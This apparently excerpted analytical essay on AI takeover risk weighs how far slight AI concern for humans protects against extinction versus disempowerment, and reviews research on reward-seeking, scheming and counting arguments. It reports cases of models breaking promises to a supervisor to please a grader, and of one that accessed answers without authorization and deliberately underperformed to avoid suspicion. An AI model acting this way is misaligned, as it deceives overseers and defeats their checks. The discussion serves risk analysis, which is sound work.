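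A comment on Redwood Research's post imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so the commenter expects it to give up a small fraction of the universe to keep us alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a post on LessWrong, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion. If each has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars. This AI would leave us our sunlight, which is a tiny fraction of one star's output. But it would kill everyone to avoid a delay that lost it a trillionth of the universe, Christiano's lowest figure, because 400 million stars are worth fifty times as many points as all our lives.

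Few of us would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if we could do a lot of good with the galaxy. If AIs pick up that attitude from us, a small share of concern for humans would protect us however much they stood to gain, but it might not if they simply add up value across the universe.

Thorstad doubts that misalignment will be bad enough to satisfy either measure. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model understands why the plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence of how heavily it would weigh those reasons if it had the power to act and a great deal to gain, which is what the two measures are about.

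### Alive but not in control

Thorstad's measures cover disempowerment rather than death, and slight concern for humans is much less likely to prevent disempowerment than death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the two as separate endpoints. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way of getting it back. This could happen to people who are healthy and rich. Letting machines make many of our decisions doesn't count as permanent disempowerment as long as we can still replace the machines.

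Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes the three forms Bales says this can take. In domination, AIs actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. An AI that cared about us slightly might avoid the first two by giving us a pleasant planet and leaving us to ourselves, but we would still have no say in anything beyond it.

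An AI would give up far more by leaving humans in control than by letting them survive. The first three rows below use Redwood Research's estimates for a powerful and patient AI, and the last two follow from what the AI would give up.

| What people keep | Rough cost to the AI, as a share of everything |
|---|---|
| Their minds, as computer programs | a trillionth |
| Their bodies, in shelters | between the rows above and below |
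| A habitable Earth | under a billionth |
| A tenth of the reachable galaxies | a tenth |
| The final say over what the AI does | possibly everything |

An AI that valued both our survival and our freedom at a millionth of everything it valued would let us keep the Earth, but nothing listed below that in the table. An AI would let us overrule it only if it cared about our control nearly as much as about all its other goals combined, or if it had some limit that stopped it from taking control.

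*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects roughly this outcome if AI development continues on its present course. AIs might feel about us as we would about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which most people wouldn't want to see die out if keeping it going were safe and took few resources. The post is fairly optimistic about daily life in such a world, because farm animals suffer only as a result of being useful to people, and a mature superintelligence would have no use for us and so no reason to make our lives worse. But we would lose nearly all of the four billion galaxies, and with them any chance for our descendants to become comparable to the AIs. A commenter called this balance fragile, since we would die out if the AIs valued us a little less and share power with them if they valued us a little more. The table suggests a wider range, because sharing power with us would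 take far more resources than keeping us alive.

How bad it would be for humans to survive but lose the galaxies depends on what one cares about. Another commenter on Soares's original post told him that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die if they might just lose the galaxies. Soares replied that he didn't expect AI to confine people to the solar system instead of killing them. The commenter's point still applies to anyone who does. Christiano thinks that handing control of the universe to AIs would be a very serious and probably mistaken decision even if everyone survived. So he and Soares disagree much more about survival than about control.

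The premise about indifferent agents therefore needs to change. For extinction, it should be that somebody will build an agent that can kill us, values our survival less than what it would gain by killing us, and has no constraint that stops it. For disempowerment, it should be that somebody will build an agent that can take permanent control and values our having control less than what it would gain by taking it. An AI that assigned humans a millionth of all value wouldn't be indifferent, but it could easily meet the conditions for disempowerment, and could also meet those for extinction if it had to win a war.

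## How does one get from a possible indifferent agent to a likely catastrophe?

The universal premise doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build an indifferent superintelligence, and neither does the existential premise if it only claims that such an agent is possible. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, we need to know how people train AI systems, what goals the systems acquire, and what happens when one of them has the wrong goals.

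### Possible, likely and independent

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three claims that people make in the name of orthogonality:

- Almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motivation are independent, so learning how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about what it wants.

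The post criticizes people for defending the claim about theory, which is easy to defend, and then talking as if they had established one of the others. This may be partly because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, and some respondents may have understood "no relationship" as "no logical guarantee".

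Even if intelligence were independent of indifference to humans, that wouldn't make a catastrophe likely. Suppose that 1 percent of AIs are indifferent to humans at every level of intelligence. The two are then independent, but 99 percent of superintelligences care about us. They would be just as independent if 99 percent of AIs at every level were indifferent. Independence sounds alarming because of a further assumption, that an AI's goal is like a random draw from an enormous range of goals, most of which are bad for us.

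A reader of the post, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argued that people could in principle give a car any goal, but that we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals cars will have. The post lists reasons why most advanced AIs might turn out friendly, especially that software engineers overwhelmingly don't want to wipe out the world. That is a good reason to doubt that AIs' goals will be drawn at random. But engineers who want a safe machine can still fail to build one, so anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain why they would fail.

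### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument about systems that people will build and use, instead of systems that could exist. Its six premises concern the period up to 2070. Roughly, they are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems will also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.
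2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
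5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

We can assess these premises without knowing whether a superintelligence could want to count sand. They also don't include indifference. A system with "problems with its objectives" might care about people quite a lot, as long as it cared more about something it could get by taking power.

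Premise 4 is a "some" claim about real systems, like the actual reading of the existential premise, but it includes much more. An AI that wanted only a stick of gum would make the existential premise true, whereas premise 4 requires systems that seek power and do great damage. Premise 4 therefore avoids having to infer what one indifferent agent will do from what most agents do, but its defenders must argue for everything it includes.

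Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The result was about 5 percent in April 2021, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Six moderately likely premises are enough to produce numbers this small, since the product is about 5 percent if each has a probability of 61 percent, and about 10 percent if each has 68 percent. Carlsmith calls the original estimate "highly-unstable", which seems right, since it combines judgments about engineering, economics and politics decades ahead.

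The argument still relies partly on instrumental convergence. Thorstad points out that people defend premise 3 by saying that power helps with so many goals that it is hard to find a useful one it doesn't help with. They defend premise 4 similarly. Doubts about how many agents would seek power are therefore also doubts about these two premises.

### Counting goals

Counting possible goals is a quicker way to get a probability. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if we draw from a collection with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Most possible goals give no weight to human welfare. So unless we have a good reason to think that training selects the few that give it some, a trained superintelligence will probably be indifferent.

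In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a counting argument for expecting AIs to scheme, that is, to pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can pursue other aims later. The argument, which Carlsmith had discussed earlier, is that many goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well without scheming. Their objection applies equally to arguments that count indifferent goals.

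Their main example is a neural network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these sums. The number of rules that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those rules get most of the other sums wrong. Such networks nevertheless learn to do new sums, although counting the rules would lead us to expect them to memorize their examples and fail on the rest.

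Networks can represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. On a task where guessing would give 50 percent, these networks scored below 53 percent on new examples, while a normally trained network scored 98.5 percent. Normal training avoided the bad networks even though their internal settings were similar to those of the good one.

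Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. (It has nothing to do with indifference to humans.) The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to be fair. If we apply it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to usually balance on an edge or a corner. If we apply it to just two possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, we would give everything a 50 percent chance.

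The chance of getting an indifferent AI depends on the number of goals of each kind multiplied by how strongly training favours them. Suppose there are 999 indifferent goals and one friendly goal. If training is ten times as likely to produce the friendly goal as any particular indifferent one, the AI will be friendly about 1 percent of the time. If training is ten thousand times as likely to produce it, the figure is about 91 percent. The count is the same in both cases, so anyone who uses it to predict indifference is also assuming something about how strongly training favours the friendly goal.

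Carlsmith replied that the fact that networks learn addition might not tell us much about whether they scheme. He compared this to guessing where a man called Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to Chinese. We then learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options would have misled us about his leisure, but it isn't clear that we should change our minds much about the restaurant.

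The comparison is partly fair, but we know more about training than about Bob. Developers choose the data and rewards, and test the results. Carlsmith accepted that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count, and would be more useful than debating the principle of indifference.

He also raised a problem with treating the addition result as such evidence. The evidence that the network has learned addition is that it gives the right answers to new sums. A schemer would also give the right answers on new tests, because it wants to pass them. So networks' success on new examples shows that training favours some kinds of rule over others, but not that it favours sincere helpfulness over scheming.

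### Is there a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope also object that an AI may not contain a separate goal at all. They reject "goal realism", the view that a goal is a basic part of the machine that explains its behaviour. They argue that an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that people then describe the pattern as a goal. If they are right, it makes no sense to count the possible contents of an AI's "goal slot", because it has no such slot.

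They describe a hospital computer that uses a language model to generate many treatment plans, then picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The computer seems to have the goal of avoiding lawsuits. Yet generating more plans would probably turn up silly ones that fool the rating program, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever without operating. It wouldn't lead the computer to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

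This is a good warning against assuming that any score inside a machine will turn it into a paperclip maximizer. The silly plan would still be terrible for the patients, but it wouldn't be a takeover. Carlsmith answered that goals do help to explain what people do. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to be there and can see that the flight will take them. The AIs in premise 1 do make plans, and if an AI plans this way, it doesn't matter much whether its goal is a separate part or a pattern of habits.

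Belrose and Pope also say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That would be enough if training could cover those situations. But a real chance to take power without being stopped is hard to include in training, and that is when a final goal would matter most.

### How large do training errors get?

Researchers have many small examples of training going wrong. Thorstad describes two main causes. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Or an agent may learn a goal that only happens to fit its training. One agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were plenty, and in new places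 it chopped as fast as it could until it had destroyed the forest.

Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that developers may not notice some of them. He doubts that they will grow large enough for an AI to accept the disempowerment of humanity, and gives several reasons:

- Developers of simple systems had to reduce what they wanted to a formula. A superintelligence that understands instructions and morality wouldn't need to receive its goals so crudely.
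- As systems train in more varied environments, they have fewer chances to learn the wrong lesson. Any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests.
- No known case of an agent learning the wrong goal comes close to the size of error that a catastrophe requires, and many of the cases involve very simple systems.

The last point is true, but no existing system could disempower humanity, so we wouldn't expect to have seen such a case yet. Thorstad's other reasons are strongest against mistakes that come from ignorance, like those of the key-collecting agent, which had no representation of what its designers wanted. A capable language model usually does have one, so the worry is that it might do something else anyway. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about whether that happens.

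### Reward-seeking in o3

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic program, assigns the rewards. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second kind of model a reward-seeker. Both kinds behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

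In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse.

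Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The figures are the rates at which they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. The difference matters more than the individual percentages, because the documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break promises less often.

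The researchers gave the grader and someone else opposing preferences so that a model couldn't please both. In early trials, they had told a model about only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The researchers checked the method with opposing preferences on models trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time.

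Later versions of o3 also followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, when the results were averaged over 14 coding tests. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward-seeking with cheating. The game-playing systems that went round in circles to collect points were cheating, but they had no concept of a reward. A model that considered cheating on a test, but did the work properly because it thought the grader would notice, would be seeking reward without cheating. It would behave well only as long as it expected the grader to catch any cheating.

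What o3 wants for its own sake remains unclear. If it wanted only the grader's approval, it would have an indifferent goal. But it might want approval as a means, for instance to stop its developers from changing another of its goals. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish these cases. The model could also care about its users to some degree but give in to the grader when the two conflict. The results also apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested.

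A final goal of getting reward wouldn't necessarily make an AI try to take over either. An AI that cared only about its score on the present task would, like the gum-buyer, have little use for the world's resources. One that cared about all its future scores would have a reason to protect and control whatever produces them. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process as an extreme possibility, but their experiment didn't test for it.

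The result may also not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failure on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

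### Why varied training might favour it

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts at a task, and succeeds 60 percent of the time in those attempts and 40 percent of the time in the others. If training reinforces only the successes, 60 percent of the reinforced attempts will include thinking about the grader.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated learner. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a separate trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur with high quality, and less common when it tended to occur with low quality. It couldn't spread if none of the available actions had it.

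Variety in training affects which traits are reinforced most. In 1,000 training attempts at the same puzzle, a trick that works only on that puzzle can earn reinforcement 1,000 times. If we instead divide the attempts evenly among 100 puzzles, each such trick can earn reinforcement at most ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader wants might help in all 1,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* found a similar pattern in a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking was very rare at the start, enough variety made it dominant by the end.

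The toy model doesn't show that this happens in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, which could help researchers test ideas like this one. If the idea is right, it is a problem for Thorstad's expectation that broader training leaves less room for error, because variety may remove narrow mistakes, like valuing keys, while encouraging a more general one.

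But trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety favours it over narrow tricks, just as it favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over it only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, so the size of that advantage depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. The mathematics also applies to any measurable trait, including a coding habit, so a trait that spreads needn't be a final goal.

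### Cheating and hostile answers

Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o comes from a conversation in which the model refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of cancer research. A model may behave differently when it is working on a task. The later version of o3 sometimes broke its promise even when it acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with what its developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

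A model can therefore understand what people want from it and still do something else, so the good moral reasoning Thorstad found in conversation is weak evidence about behaviour. But neither case shows that the model generally gave people's interests no weight, since the task may have led it to neglect other considerations.

Other models have expressed hostility. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security.

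The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, not just how to write bad code. That doesn't mean it acquired a hostile final goal. A language model can write a villain's lines without planning to carry them out, and a model that gives normal answers 80 percent of the time isn't behaving like an agent with one fixed aim. The experiment is better evidence of how large training errors can be, since a narrow fault in the data had broad effects. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which learning to cheat in training also made models behave worse on unrelated tasks.

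Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without this on more than 80 percent of over 50 tests of good behaviour, including tests from areas that the training didn't cover. So the broad effects of training could amplify developers' successes as well as their mistakes. None of these experiments gives the probability that a superintelligence would be indifferent.

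### Counting systems

Even if that probability is small, someone might argue that people will build so many advanced AIs that one of them is bound to go wrong. Suppose each has a chance p of being indifferent, independently of the others. The chance that none of n systems is indifferent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is indifferent is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each AI system independently has a 1 percent chance of being indifferent to us, the chance that at least one of 100 systems is indifferent is about 63 percent. With 500 systems, it is over 99 percent. On these assumptions, it could be nearly certain that an indifferent AI will exist, even if almost every AI cared about us.

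The weak point is the assumption that the agents' goals are independent. Companies run many copies of the same model. If the goals of a hundred copies depend only on their shared training, then either all of them are indifferent or none are, and the chance that at least one is indifferent is just 1 percent. With five separately trained models and 20 copies of each, the chance is about 5 percent.

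Different companies' models may also fail together, because the companies use similar methods and data. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the industry's method has a flaw. Each system has a 10 percent chance of being indifferent if the flaw exists, and no chance if it doesn't. Each system's overall chance is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of a hundred is indifferent is now about 10 percent, because it can't exceed the chance that the flaw exists.

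If we know only that each of the hundred systems has a 1 percent chance of being indifferent, the chance that at least one is indifferent could be anywhere from 1 percent to 100 percent. It would be 100 percent if exactly one system always turned out indifferent. So to use the formula, we have to know how failures are related as well as how common they are.

To cause a catastrophe, an indifferent system would also have to get past its overseers and prevail against other AIs, many of which might be helping people to stop it. Suppose in the independent case an indifferent system has only a 1 percent chance of doing so. Each of the hundred systems then has a one in 10,000 chance of being indifferent and prevailing, so the total risk is about 1 percent.

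Now suppose that all hundred are copies. There is a 1 percent chance that they are indifferent, but if they are, there is no friendly AI to oppose them. If they would then succeed 80 percent of the time, the total risk is 0.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the 63 percent figure can be a very misleading guide to the risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one indifferent system is 63 times as high in the independent case, but the risk is nearly the same.

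Indifferent copies might not work together. Copies with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible share an aim, but copies that each seek their own reward might compete. Shared training also helps the overseers. If they catch one copy misbehaving, they learn something about all the others and can withdraw them together. They would learn much less about the other 99 if they caught one of a hundred unrelated systems.

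A catastrophe could also come from many separate failures that together leave people without power, rather than from one AI that defeats all the rest. Carlsmith allows for this, which is why premise 5 adds up the power-seeking of different systems. In that case the number of bad systems matters a great deal, and one in a hundred might be too few. A single indifferent AI would be enough only if it had a large lead over the others or could do irreversible harm before anyone could respond.
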